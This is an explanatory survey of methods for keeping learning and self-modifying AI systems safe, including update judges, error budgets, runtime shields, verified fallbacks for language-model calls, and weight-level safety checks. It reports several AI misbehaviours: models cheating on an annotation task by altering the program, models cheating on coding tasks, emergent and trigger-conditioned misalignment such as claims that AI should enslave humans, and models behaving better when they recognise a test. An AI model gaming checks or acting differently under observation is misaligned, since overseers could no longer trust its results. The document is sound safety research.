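DoppelVet abstains if the score falls between its two thresholds, if reversing the order changes the verdict, or if no equivalent variant behaves differently. The system then keeps its current state. DoppelVet never installs the variant automatically.

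Duan and colleagues tested nine language models as judges. Each test pair had one harmful and one harmless update, and the table shows the percentage of pairs in which the judge gave the harmful update the higher risk score. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Test | Update judged alone | Update compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | Simulated worlds | 76.2% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Simulated worlds | 49.3% | 92.5% |
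| Claude Opus 5 | Simulated worlds | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Average of nine models | Customer-service agents | 68.1% | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Customer-service agents | 89.5% | 93.7% |

Comparison helped weaker judges most. In the simulated worlds, the strongest models could already recognise nearly all the harm from a single run.

In a longer experiment, 464 starting programs each went through ten generations of updates. With the original check, 30.39% fell below their initial safety score at some point. With DoppelVet, only two programs (0.43%) did, and both had recovered by the end. With a rival method, in which four critics judged each update separately, 6.68% fell below their initial score. DoppelVet kept 89.58% of the safe updates and rejected or abstained on the rest.

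The gains were much smaller for customer-service agents. With the memories DoppelVet selected, agents violated a policy in 34 of 176 conversations, compared with 40 under the original check. DoppelVet chose the safer memory in 17 of 28 pairs whose memories earned equal rewards but differed in safety, a result that random choice would match or beat 17% of the time.

The method needs a system that engineers can return to an earlier state, and it can require many runs. With 20 variants and 10 test cases, it adds 200 runs and two calls to the judge. Because the judge compares the proposed update with a variant, it may miss a harm that both cause, such as blocking a fire exit. For a known safety goal, engineers should measure violations directly. DoppelVet is more useful for harms that nobody thought to measure but that a judge may recognise when comparing two runs.

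### What a clean record shows

Suppose a strategy violates a safety goal with probability p on each run. The chance that n independent runs contain no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. If no violation occurs in n runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n for large n.

| Clean runs | Violation rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 2 | Up to 78% |
| 5 | Up to 45% |
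| 30 | Up to 10% |
| 300 | Up to 1% |
| 3,000 | Up to 0.1% |

The Self-Healing Harness replays at most two protected cases at once. Even if both are clean, a rule could still spoil three quarters of such cases. Even 300 clean runs support only the claim that the violation rate is below 1%. If the vehicle used a strategy 200 times a day, a 1% rate would mean two violations a day. A single violation in 300 runs raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

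The runs must be independent and resemble the situations in which the system will use the learned change. Replaying one recorded shift change 300 times mostly tests the system on that shift change. As Wei, Guan and colleagues note, repeated runs of a task reduce random variation but do not count as additional tasks.

### Testing on recorded data alone

Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced *high-confidence policy improvement* in 2015 for cases where engineers have records of the old behaviour but no safe way to try the new one. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) describes a version of the procedure that divides the recorded runs into a small training set and a larger test set. The program uses the training set to find the most promising policy, then tests that policy for safety once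 on the test set. If the test does not show with the required confidence that performance stays above a set limit, the program returns "no solution found".

Testing only one policy makes a lucky pass less likely. If engineers tested 20 inadequate policies and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. Repeatedly revising a policy after seeing its test results causes the same problem.

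To estimate how a new policy would perform, the method gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would be more likely to produce than the old one. This works poorly for long tasks. Suppose the old policy chose left or right at random at ten junctions, and the new one always goes left. Only about one recorded run in 1,024 matches the new policy, and it counts 1,024 times as much as an ordinary run, so a few runs determine the whole estimate. According to *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019), the variance of such estimates grows exponentially with the length of the task.

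*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) describes a method that avoids this by learning a new policy where there is enough data and copying the old one elsewhere. The delivery vehicle might adopt a new way of waiting in the east corridor, where it has hundreds of recordings, and keep its old behaviour in a corridor it has visited twice. The new policy is meant to perform at least as well as the old one, but it keeps any faults in the old behaviour wherever data are scarce.

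### Errors across many updates

Even when each update has a low risk of being harmful, the combined risk over many updates can be high. If each of 100 accepted changes has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

An *error budget* limits the total. Engineers choose an overall probability of error δ, such as 5%, and give each test a share αₖ so that the shares never add up to more than δ. If they don't know how many updates there will be, they can use

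αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1)),

where k is the number of the test. The shares get smaller quickly enough that even an endless series adds up to δ.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies this to self-modification. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test. The chance of accepting a change that brings no improvement is at most αₖ on test k, so the chance of ever accepting one is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most δ. This holds even if earlier results influence later proposals.

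The guarantee holds only if engineers finalize the candidate and the test before collecting the data, and count failed or interrupted tests against the budget. The system must also be unable to alter the evaluator or the record of the budget, and preventing this requires separate protection.

Later tests need more evidence because their shares are smaller. The table shows how many paired comparisons are enough for a change that truly adds 5 percentage points to have an 80% chance of acceptance. The counts come from a formula in the paper, with δ = 5%.

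| Test | Allowed error | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | About 8,100 |
| 2nd | 0.83% | About 9,600 |
| 10th | 0.045% | About 13,100 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | About 18,200 |

Other tests may need fewer comparisons, but small improvements always require a lot of data. In this formula, halving the improvement quadruples the number needed.

Wu and colleagues first tried the method on a numerical problem with known answers. When a program accepted changes after only eight comparisons, 76.5% of 2,000 runs included at least one change that brought no improvement. With the error budget, no runs did, but the program needed 8.9 times as many comparisons. A simpler program that allowed a 5% error on every test also made no errors and needed slightly fewer comparisons than the budgeted one. In simulations with random effects, the budget reduced the share of runs with an error from 3–4% to about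 0.2%. Nearly all the errors it prevented involved accepting changes that had no effect, and it also rejected useful changes more often.

They then used the method to train an image classifier. The first candidate was 11.9 points more accurate on 25,000 comparisons, so the program accepted it. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development, but its advantage disappeared on newly drawn images, so the program rejected it.

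Engineers may also want to stop a test early if the evidence is already strong. With an ordinary test, checking the results repeatedly makes a chance pass more likely. An *anytime-valid* test avoids this by working like a series of bets. It starts with one unit and bets half its total on the candidate each time the two versions give different results. The total is multiplied by 1.5 if the candidate did better and by 0.5 if it did worse. If the candidate is no better than the old version, the chance of ever reaching 1/α units is at most α. For α = 2.5%, the target is 40 units, which ten wins in a row would exceed.

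*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) combines tests of this kind with a fixed error budget in a coding agent. With the full set of methods, the agent solved four more of 52 software problems than a control did when using one model, and five more when using another. Much of this gain may come from other parts of the system, such as generating several solutions and choosing the best. Wu and colleagues add that Sengupta does not prove that the combined system is safe.

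An error budget controls only the quantity under test. Wu and colleagues test average performance, and they acknowledge that their test does not limit rare catastrophic losses. A change that makes nearly every delivery faster could pass even if it blocks a fire exit once in 10,000 runs. Engineers can test the violation rate separately, but showing with 95% confidence that it is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a violation. For violations that rare, the system also needs a way to stop the dangerous action just before it happens.

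## Enforcing safety goals at run time

The methods so far evaluate a learned change before the system keeps it. Engineers can instead let the learner change freely and add a *shield*, a fixed component outside the learner that blocks or replaces actions that would violate a safety goal. The shield checks each action just before the system takes it, so it applies equally to a strategy the delivery vehicle learned five minutes ago and one it has used for months.

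Penalising violations during training gives weaker protection than run-time enforcement, though it seems simpler. Sifakis explains that a learner that maximises its expected total reward may accept an occasional violation in exchange for better results elsewhere. Limiting the average number of violations does not rule them out in any particular state either.

### Shields around a learner

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put a shield. A shield placed before the learner gives it a list of safe actions at every step, and the learner picks one. A shield placed after the learner checks the action it chose and replaces it if it is unsafe. The second arrangement requires no change to the learner, so engineers can add it to a finished system.

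Engineers compute the shield in advance from the safety goals, written in temporal logic, and a rough model of how the surroundings may respond to each action. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at full flow could add 6 litres. Within these limits, the learner can work out how to run the tank on the least energy.

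A shield of this kind can enforce any goal whose violation becomes certain at a definite moment. All three of the vehicle's goals qualify, including the stop goal, which has a two-second limit. The requirement that every order eventually leads to a delivery does not qualify, because a late delivery might still arrive.

*CommonUppRoad* (Gu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to driving. The framework connects a model checker to a toolset with almost 4,000 scenarios from real traffic. A search first finds the actions that keep the modelled car on the road and clear of obstacles. Reinforcement learning then optimises the driving, for example for speed, using only those actions. Gu and colleagues point out that formal methods often cannot handle busy intersections with many human drivers and complex rules.

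### A trusted backup controller

The *Simplex* architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, switches to a complete backup controller instead of replacing single actions. Normally, a complex controller that performs well but has not been fully verified runs the system. A simpler, verified backup takes over before the system reaches a state from which the backup could no longer keep it safe. Sha cited the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used the older control laws of the Boeing 747. Engineers can replace the complex controller, or let it learn, without verifying the backup again.

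The delivery vehicle's backup could be to brake to a halt, but halting in front of a fire exit would violate the goal of keeping exits clear. Separate shields for separate goals can also conflict, since one may allow only braking while another allows only driving on. Engineers should therefore compute a single shield from all the goals together, so that it can keep the vehicle out of places where no action would satisfy them all.

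### Looking beyond the next step

Some shields check only whether the next action would lead directly to a dangerous state. Sifakis objects that this protection is local, because a sequence of actions can end in danger even if each one passes the check. Alshiekh and colleagues make a similar point about a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

Suppose the delivery vehicle also works in a loading hall, where it may travel at 2 m/s but must never cross the edge of the loading platform. Its brakes slow it by B = 1 m/s², and it decides whether to brake every T = 0.5 seconds. If it carries on at speed v, it covers a distance of vT before it can start braking, and then v²/2B while it brakes. The total is

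vT + v²/2B = 2 × 0.5 + 2²/(2 × 1) = 3 m.

A next-step check allows the vehicle to continue if it will still be on the platform half a second later. A stopping-distance check allows it to continue only if it is at least 3 m from the edge. The table shows a vehicle that starts 4.5 m from the edge and always tries to continue at 2 m/s.

| Distance to the edge | Next-step check | Stopping-distance check |
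|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m | Carry on | Carry on |
| 3.5 m | Carry on | Carry on |
| 2.5 m | Carry on | Brake, and stop 0.5 m from the edge |
| 1.5 m | Carry on | |
| 0.5 m | Brake, but stopping takes 2 m | |

The stopping-distance check keeps the vehicle in a set of states from which it can always stay safe. Let d be the distance to the edge. The set W contains every combination of speed and distance for which

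d ≥ v²/2B,

meaning that the vehicle would stop in time if it braked now. If the vehicle is in W and passes the check, it will still be in W at its next decision. If it fails the check, it brakes, which also keeps it in W. A vehicle that starts in W therefore never leaves, however many decisions it makes, and no state in W is over the edge.

When a model has a finite number of states, a program can compute such a set. It starts with every state that violates no goal, then repeatedly removes any state in which every available action could lead outside the set, until no such states remain. Alshiekh and colleagues call the result the *winning region* because they treat the problem as a game between the system and its surroundings. As *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) explains, a shield built from the most permissive safe strategy blocks only actions that leave this region.

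This answers Sifakis's objection for invariant goals if the model is correct, but it does not meet his wider requirement that plans also keep the agent's other goals achievable.

### From a proof to a monitor

Nathan Fulton and André Platzer developed a barrier for learning systems that rests on a machine-checked proof. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes the logic behind it, which represents a system as a program that combines decisions with equations of motion. Engineers use a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, to prove a statement of the form

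start → [(control; motion)*] safe.

This means that if the starting condition holds, the system stays safe however many times it decides and then moves. The proof requires a condition that holds at the start, implies safety and remains true after each round of deciding and moving. For the vehicle in the loading hall, the condition that defines W meets all three requirements.

The proof does not have to cover how the learned controller makes its choices. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate this with a train that must stop before a point e. The verified model allows the train to brake at any time. It may accelerate at a rate A only if

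x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e,

where x is its position. Engineers can train a controller for speed, comfort or low energy use, and a monitor replaces acceleration with braking whenever this condition fails. With A = 0, the formula gives the delivery vehicle's 3 m. If the vehicle wanted to accelerate at 0.5 m/s², it would need about 3.6 m.

KeYmaera X includes ModelPlex, a method that turns such proofs into monitors that run alongside the system. One monitor can check the controller's choices, and another can check whether the system moves as the model predicts. If the system moves differently, the proof no longer applies. In later work, Fulton and Platzer steered systems back towards safety when their behaviour went beyond what the model described well.

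### A slippery floor

Suppose a spill near the platform edge halves the vehicle's braking to 0.5 m/s². It now needs

2 × 0.5 + 2²/(2 × 0.5) = 5 m.

A shield built with the old figure still lets the vehicle continue at 3.5 m from the edge and starts braking at 2.5 m. Braking alone takes 4 m, so the vehicle goes over the edge at about 1.2 m/s. The proof is valid, but one of its assumptions is false. A monitor that compares the vehicle's motion with the model could detect the weak braking, but only after braking had started, which is too late. A brief brake test on entering the hall could give an earlier warning, but only about the stretch of floor used for the test.

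The shields that Alshiekh and colleagues compute have the same weakness. If the surroundings do something the model excludes, the calculation counts the rest of the run as a win for the system, so the shield may allow any action from then on. Errors in perception or in the map also invalidate a shield's guarantee, as they do a proof's.

Engineers could always assume the weaker braking, but this would slow the vehicle down. With 3 m of clear floor ahead, it could travel at only 1.5 m/s instead of 2 m/s. Feng and colleagues reduce this cost with an adaptive shield, which starts with cautious assumptions and relaxes them as the system takes measurements. In one version, the train's actual acceleration is

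a = θu + φ,

where u is the acceleration the controller requests, and θ and φ are unknown. The shield uses noisy measurements of a to calculate limits on the unknowns. Tighter limits can only add states to the safe set, so new knowledge never makes the current state unsafe.

Each new limit has a small chance of being wrong and uses up part of an error budget ε. Feng and colleagues prove that the system stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − ε, if the surroundings fit the model. Once the budget runs out, the limits stay fixed and the shield keeps working. In an invented example, the delivery vehicle measures its braking 25 times and gets an average of 0.95 m/s², with a random error in each measurement that has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s². Allowing a one-in-a-million chance of error, the shield can assume braking of at least 0.76 m/s², which reduces the assumed stopping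 distance from the cautious 5 m to about 3.6 m.

The learner can choose which measurements to use, but it must do so without access to their values. With access, it could select the most favourable ones, and the shield would overestimate how well the brakes work.

This version assumes that θ and φ never change. Another allows an unknown quantity, such as the slope of a track, to vary with position, but assumes a known limit on how quickly it varies. A spill can break either assumption, because it has a sharp edge and can appear after the vehicle has measured the floor. Goals can also change during operation. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) describes shields that adapt to such changes.

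### Guarding the outputs of a language model

A check with a trusted backup can also protect software that calls language models. In SEVerA, Banerjee and colleagues attach a separate contract to each model call, because one call may have to produce a program and another a formula. A planning model proposes these guarded calls and writes a program that uses them. Dafny's verifier checks the program, and training can then improve the models inside it.

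In the annotation task described earlier, models sometimes cheat by changing the program itself. A guarded call prevents this in four steps:

1. The agent builds a prompt, and the model produces an annotated program.
2. A checker tests the output against the contract, which requires a valid program that matches the original except for its annotations.
3. If the output fails, the agent adds the failed conditions to the prompt and tries again, up to five attempts in total.
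4. If all five fail, a verified fallback supplies the result. Here it returns the original program unchanged, which meets the contract.

The first three steps form a *rejection sampler*, a procedure that draws samples until one passes a test. On one set of programs, passing along the failed conditions reduced use of the fallback from 9.1% to 5.1% and raised the success rate from 88.8% to 97.0%.

Retraining the model cannot make a result break its contract, because every result is either an output the checker accepted or one the fallback produced. The contract contains only conditions that the checker can evaluate on a specific output, so any output it accepts meets the contract. Dafny has proved that the fallback meets the contract for every valid input. Neither guarantee depends on the model's weights, though retraining can change how often the agent needs the fallback.

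Another task shows how this leaves room for learning. An agent had to recover an unknown formula f(x) from noisy data, given two known facts: f(x) ≥ x⁰·⁸ when x is between 0 and 1, and f(x) ≥ √x when x is at least 1. The planning model proposed f(x) = a·xᵈ. Guarded neural networks supplied a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8, and the fallback moved any number outside these ranges to the nearest limit. Every permitted combination satisfies both facts, so training could adjust a and d freely within the ranges. The trained values were a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, which almost exactly reproduce the true formula, √(1.23x).

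The other tasks were customer service and writing formulas for school mathematics problems. The table compares SEVerA with the best rival on each task. The best rival was Agent-C for customer service, a hand-built agent that checks each action against company policy, and CRANE for mathematics, which restricts what a model can write.

| Task | Rival's success | Rival's violations | SEVerA's success | Use of fallback |
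|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotating programs (DafnyBench) | 81.6% | 8.2% | 89.1% | 7.9% |
| Retail customer service | 42.2% | 0% | 53.6% | 15.6% |
| Airline customer service | 39.4% | 0% | 52.6% | 21.6% |
| Mathematical formulas | 44.7% | 2.1% | 66.0% | 2.1% |

SEVerA had no violations. In the search for unknown formulas, it found a verified program for 33 of 35 problems. One rival, PySR, broke the known facts on 62.9% of the problems, and another, LLM-SR, on 31% to 34%, depending on the noise.

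The constraints also seem to have improved performance. When Banerjee and colleagues ran the same search without them, success in airline customer service fell to 44.7%, and 25.5% of conversations broke a policy. Some of the test sets were small, however. The airline test had only 38 tasks, excluding training tasks and worked examples, so the lead over Agent-C amounts to five tasks. Only the mathematics task involved retraining a language model. Retraining raised the model's success rate from 53.2% to 66.0%, with no violations before or after.

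### What the trusted checkers leave out

SEVerA's proofs assume that the user-supplied tools and rules are correct, including the program that compares two versions of a file and the one that checks actions against company policy. Banerjee and colleagues do not verify these tools and rules, and they also trust the tool that translates verified Dafny programs into Python, the language the agents run in.

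One of the proof's less obvious assumptions is that the customer-service fallback, which hands the conversation to a person, always complies with policy. If a company prohibited the handover in some situation but the checker did not include that rule, the agent would break the policy and the checker would report no violation.

A contract can also be correct but require very little. In the mathematics task, it required only a valid expression, so the fallback could answer "0" to every question. When Banerjee and colleagues tested the fallbacks alone, they succeeded in only about 5% of customer service tasks. The contracts also set no limits on time, computing costs or the number of model calls.

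### Safe but idle

Both kinds of barrier can satisfy every safety goal while the system does little useful work. In the airline test, SEVerA used its fallback, handing the customer to a person, in more than a fifth of cases. This broke no rule, but the agent had not solved those customers' problems. Similarly, a shield that assumes very poor brakes might hardly let the delivery vehicle move in a crowded corridor.

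Engineers therefore need to measure useful work separately, along with how often the barrier intervenes. They can reduce unnecessary interventions by improving the model behind the shield or by training the learner to propose acceptable actions. SEVerA trains the learner this way, rewarding a model when its outputs meet their contracts. In the mathematics task, success rose from 53.2% to 55.3% with this reward alone, to 61.7% with a reward for correct answers alone, and to 66.0% with both.

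### How a barrier can hide an unsafe strategy

A shield can also hide that a learned strategy has become dangerous. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two options for the feedback a learner gets on an unsafe action that the shield replaces. A penalty may teach the learner to avoid the action, but this isn't guaranteed. If the learner instead receives the reward earned by the safe replacement, the unsafe action looks as good as the safe one, and the final strategy may include it. Because the final strategy could be unsafe under either option, the shield has to stay on after training.

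An admission check that runs with the shield on tests the strategy and the shield together. Suppose the vehicle's old strategy triggers the shield twice in every 1,000 decisions, and a new one triggers it 60 times. In the check, both might deliver the parts on time without a violation. But if the shield acts too late in one of every 100 interventions, perhaps because of a wet floor, the old strategy causes a violation about once in 50,000 decisions and the new one about once in 1,700.

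Engineers can expose the difference by recording both the action the learner proposed and the one the vehicle took. They can also test the strategy in a simulator with the shield switched off, where an unsafe choice harms nobody. Frequent interventions may be due to a fault in the shield rather than the strategy. If the vehicle would have stopped in time without them, the shield's assumptions are too cautious.

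## Checking changes to a model's weights

If the delivery vehicle stores a strategy as a rule, engineers can read it, compare it with others and delete it. If the planner is a neural network, they might instead train it on recordings of cart riders until the vehicle slows down for riders. This training changes weights that also determine how fast the vehicle passes parked carts and how it responds to a stop signal, so the engineers have no separate strategy for riders to compare or remove.

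Proofs rarely help with large models because nobody can list every prompt a language model may receive. Anisimov and colleagues could prove that an update was safe because their grid worlds had few states.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A network that learns a new task may abruptly forget an old one, because training changes weights that the old task needs. This problem is called *catastrophic forgetting*. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes it and two remedies. The simpler remedy is replay, which mixes old data into the new training. Replay works well, but engineers have to store the old data, and the amount of stored data grows with the number of tasks.

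The other remedy, *elastic weight consolidation*, penalises movement of important weights. Training minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²,

where L_B is the error on the new task, θᵢ is a weight and θ*ᵢ is its value after the old task. Fᵢ estimates how sharply the old task's error rises when that weight moves, and λ sets how much the old task matters. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, with stiffer springs on the weights the old task relies on.

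Take a network with two weights, both equal to 1 after the old task, with F₁ = 20 and F₂ = 1. The new task needs them to add up to 4.2, and its error is half the square of the shortfall. With λ = 0.05, the three ways of training give these results:

| Training | First weight | Second weight | Rise in old error | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.10 | 2.10 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Same penalty on both weights | 1.45 | 1.45 | 2.1 | 0.85 |
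| Elastic weight consolidation | 1.10 | 3.00 | 2.1 | 0.005 |

The equal penalty protects the old task as well as elastic weight consolidation does, but it blocks much of the new learning. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on sets of ten Atari games, counting human-level play as one point per game. With ordinary training, the total score stayed below one, whereas the new method let the agent learn several games. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a later replication on images of digits, also found much less forgetting, but slightly slower learning.

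A third remedy restricts updates to directions that leave earlier behaviour unchanged. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, calculate the gradients of several reference losses, which are the directions in which the old errors change fastest. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, and g is the gradient for the new task, training follows

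g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg),

which removes the part of g that would affect the old errors. This holds only for small steps. Suppose an old behaviour depends on the product of two weights, both equal to 1. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 hardly changes the product (0.99), but moving each by 0.5 reduces it to 0.75. Sun and colleagues therefore recalculate the reference directions at regular intervals.

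All three remedies preserve only what the old data measure. In the two-weight example, the second weight moved a long way because the old task hardly used it. If a refusal had depended on that weight, and the old data contained no harmful requests, elastic weight consolidation would still have put most of the change there. To preserve refusals or safety goals, engineers have to include cases that test them. Sun and colleagues used projection to protect general ability while a model learned to be safe. Engineers could instead protect refusals while a model learns something else, by taking the reference gradients from refusals.

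### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples could compromise a language model's safety training, and that even harmless data could weaken it. The decline in self-trained models is consistent with these findings.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, investigated which harmless examples do the damage. They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples from a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, chosen in different ways. They then measured how often harmful requests from a benchmark called AdvBench succeeded:

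| Examples used | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Medium gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |

An example has a large gradient if training on it would change the weights a lot. Many of these examples were questions with very short answers, which conflicted with the models' tendency to give long ones. Bach and colleagues suspect that such examples undo safety training by returning a model towards its state before that training. The outputs of models trained on these examples did become more like those from before safety training, though this is only a correlation.

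### Preserving safety while a model keeps learning

Bach and colleagues turned this finding into a method. For each batch of training data, their program discards examples with unusually high or low error, then trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median. After they trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in a row, harmful requests succeeded 16.6% of the time with ordinary training and 6.0% with their method. Training on a random 20% of each batch gave 11.8%, so part of the benefit came from using less data.

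Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients instead reduced the rate to 3.0% but lowered the average task score from 58.1% to 56.3%. Across three models, this choice lowered task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The loss could be larger for a system that has to learn something new. The examples that most contradict its current behaviour, such as the first recordings of cart riders, may have the largest gradients, in which case the filter would drop them.

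Replay can protect safety too, but developers rarely publish the data they used for safety training. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) have the model generate substitute safety data, which they mix into later training. They report that safety declines much less across several models and tasks, with comparable task performance. Engineers should generate the data before the new training starts, since a model that has already become less safe may produce worse examples.

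A less demanding option is to let safety decline during self-training and repair it afterwards. Shao and colleagues gave one of their self-trained models, Absolute-Zero-7B-Base, a short round of safety training with 1,000 pairs of better and worse answers. On HarmBench, the model responded safely to 256 of 400 requests (64.0%) before self-training, 238 (59.5%) after it, and 251 (62.75%) after the safety training, which recovered 13 of the 18 lost responses. These differences are small, so chance may explain part of them. The repair also needed outside data and human supervision, which reduces the advantage of a system that trains itself.

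### Emergent misalignment

Some fine-tuned models still refuse harmful requests but misbehave when nobody has asked for anything harmful. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code, and asked it eight questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1.

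Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broad misbehaviour that results from narrow training. It differs from a loss of refusals. Their models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a test of refusals alone would miss the problem. Models trained to comply with such requests did not show the same broad misbehaviour. Stopping training early doesn't seem to prevent the effect reliably, and it also appears in models with no safety training.

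Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) proposed an explanation for why fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model behave badly on other subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during its original training, and that it is more likely to write insecure code when imitating a malicious one. Fine-tuning on such code would then strengthen its tendency to imitate that character on other subjects too.

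*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning also suppressed features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. A search of a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Blocking such features during training can prevent the effect, but it can also prevent other learning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) identified a small set of internal directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. With the identified directions blocked, however, the model also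 failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. Three attempts to remove the misalignment after training by editing the weights failed.

The explanation remains disputed. Betley and colleagues attribute the effect to the intent implied by the data, because the same insecure code caused no broad misalignment when the user requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. But in Nadaf's smaller model, that harmless framing led to misaligned answers in 4.5% to 8.0% of cases, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the original data.

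Models also differ greatly in how susceptible they are. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result, the average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear link to model size. Ministral also lost almost seven points of general ability, which may explain part of its score. Qwen may have shifted less because the update left some of its components untouched.

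### Remedies that hide the problem

Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on just 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. This made emergent misalignment seem easy to reverse at first, but they had measured the score with the usual kind of question.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, then tested it on both standard questions and questions formatted to resemble the harmful training data. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard questions. When they asked it to write its answers as Python strings, the rate rose to 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate for Python strings was still 22.3%.

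Training on harmless data afterwards worked better. After 10,000 helpful conversations, the rate with the Python format was 0.41%, which was still about ten times the rate without it.

Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, so that the model is less likely to adopt it generally. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained model behaved well on the standard questions, but harmless instructions, such as one to be truthful, brought the misalignment back, though they had no such effect on the original model. In a different experiment, training the model on its own answers, rather than another model's, cut the rate of misalignment under the exact training instruction from 21.6% to 11.6%.

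The delivery vehicle could develop a similar fault. Suppose some of its training recordings came from a warehouse with yellow floors where drivers ignored stop signals. After further training on good recordings, the vehicle might stop correctly in every test but still ignore stop signals on a yellow floor.

### Testing behaviour before and after an update

The most direct check is to run the old and new weights on the same cases. The cases should cover safety goals and refusals as well as task skill, with a separate score for each. Across the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested, the versions trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on Betley's eight questions, but their measured discrimination had shifted by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour.

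Engineers can strengthen such tests by training a second copy of the model on the same prompts with good answers, as Domingues and colleagues did, to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of training on the topic. They can also repeat each test question in the format of the new training data, which would have exposed the misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found. These tests still can't cover triggers that no one thinks to try.

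A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Conditional misalignment can occur without this, since the model only has to respond to a cue from its training. But it shows that a superficial feature of the prompt can greatly change how a model behaves, and signs of being tested could be such a feature. Copying real tasks into the test suite makes tests more like real use, but the model may still be able to tell them apart.

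### Comparing internal representations

Engineers can also compare what happens inside the model. The method that Wang and colleagues used has four steps:

1. Run both versions on the same prompts and record how active each feature is.
2. Rank the features by how much their activity increased.
3. Strengthen the top features in the old version and weaken them in the new one, to find those that cause the misbehaviour.
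4. Read the texts that activate these features most, to work out what they represent.

This can give an earlier warning than behavioural tests. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the malicious-character feature was already more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. The increase may have reflected a real fault, since Dubiński and colleagues also found misalignment at 5% insecure code when they used the Python format. Their mixture was different, so the comparison is only suggestive. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive.

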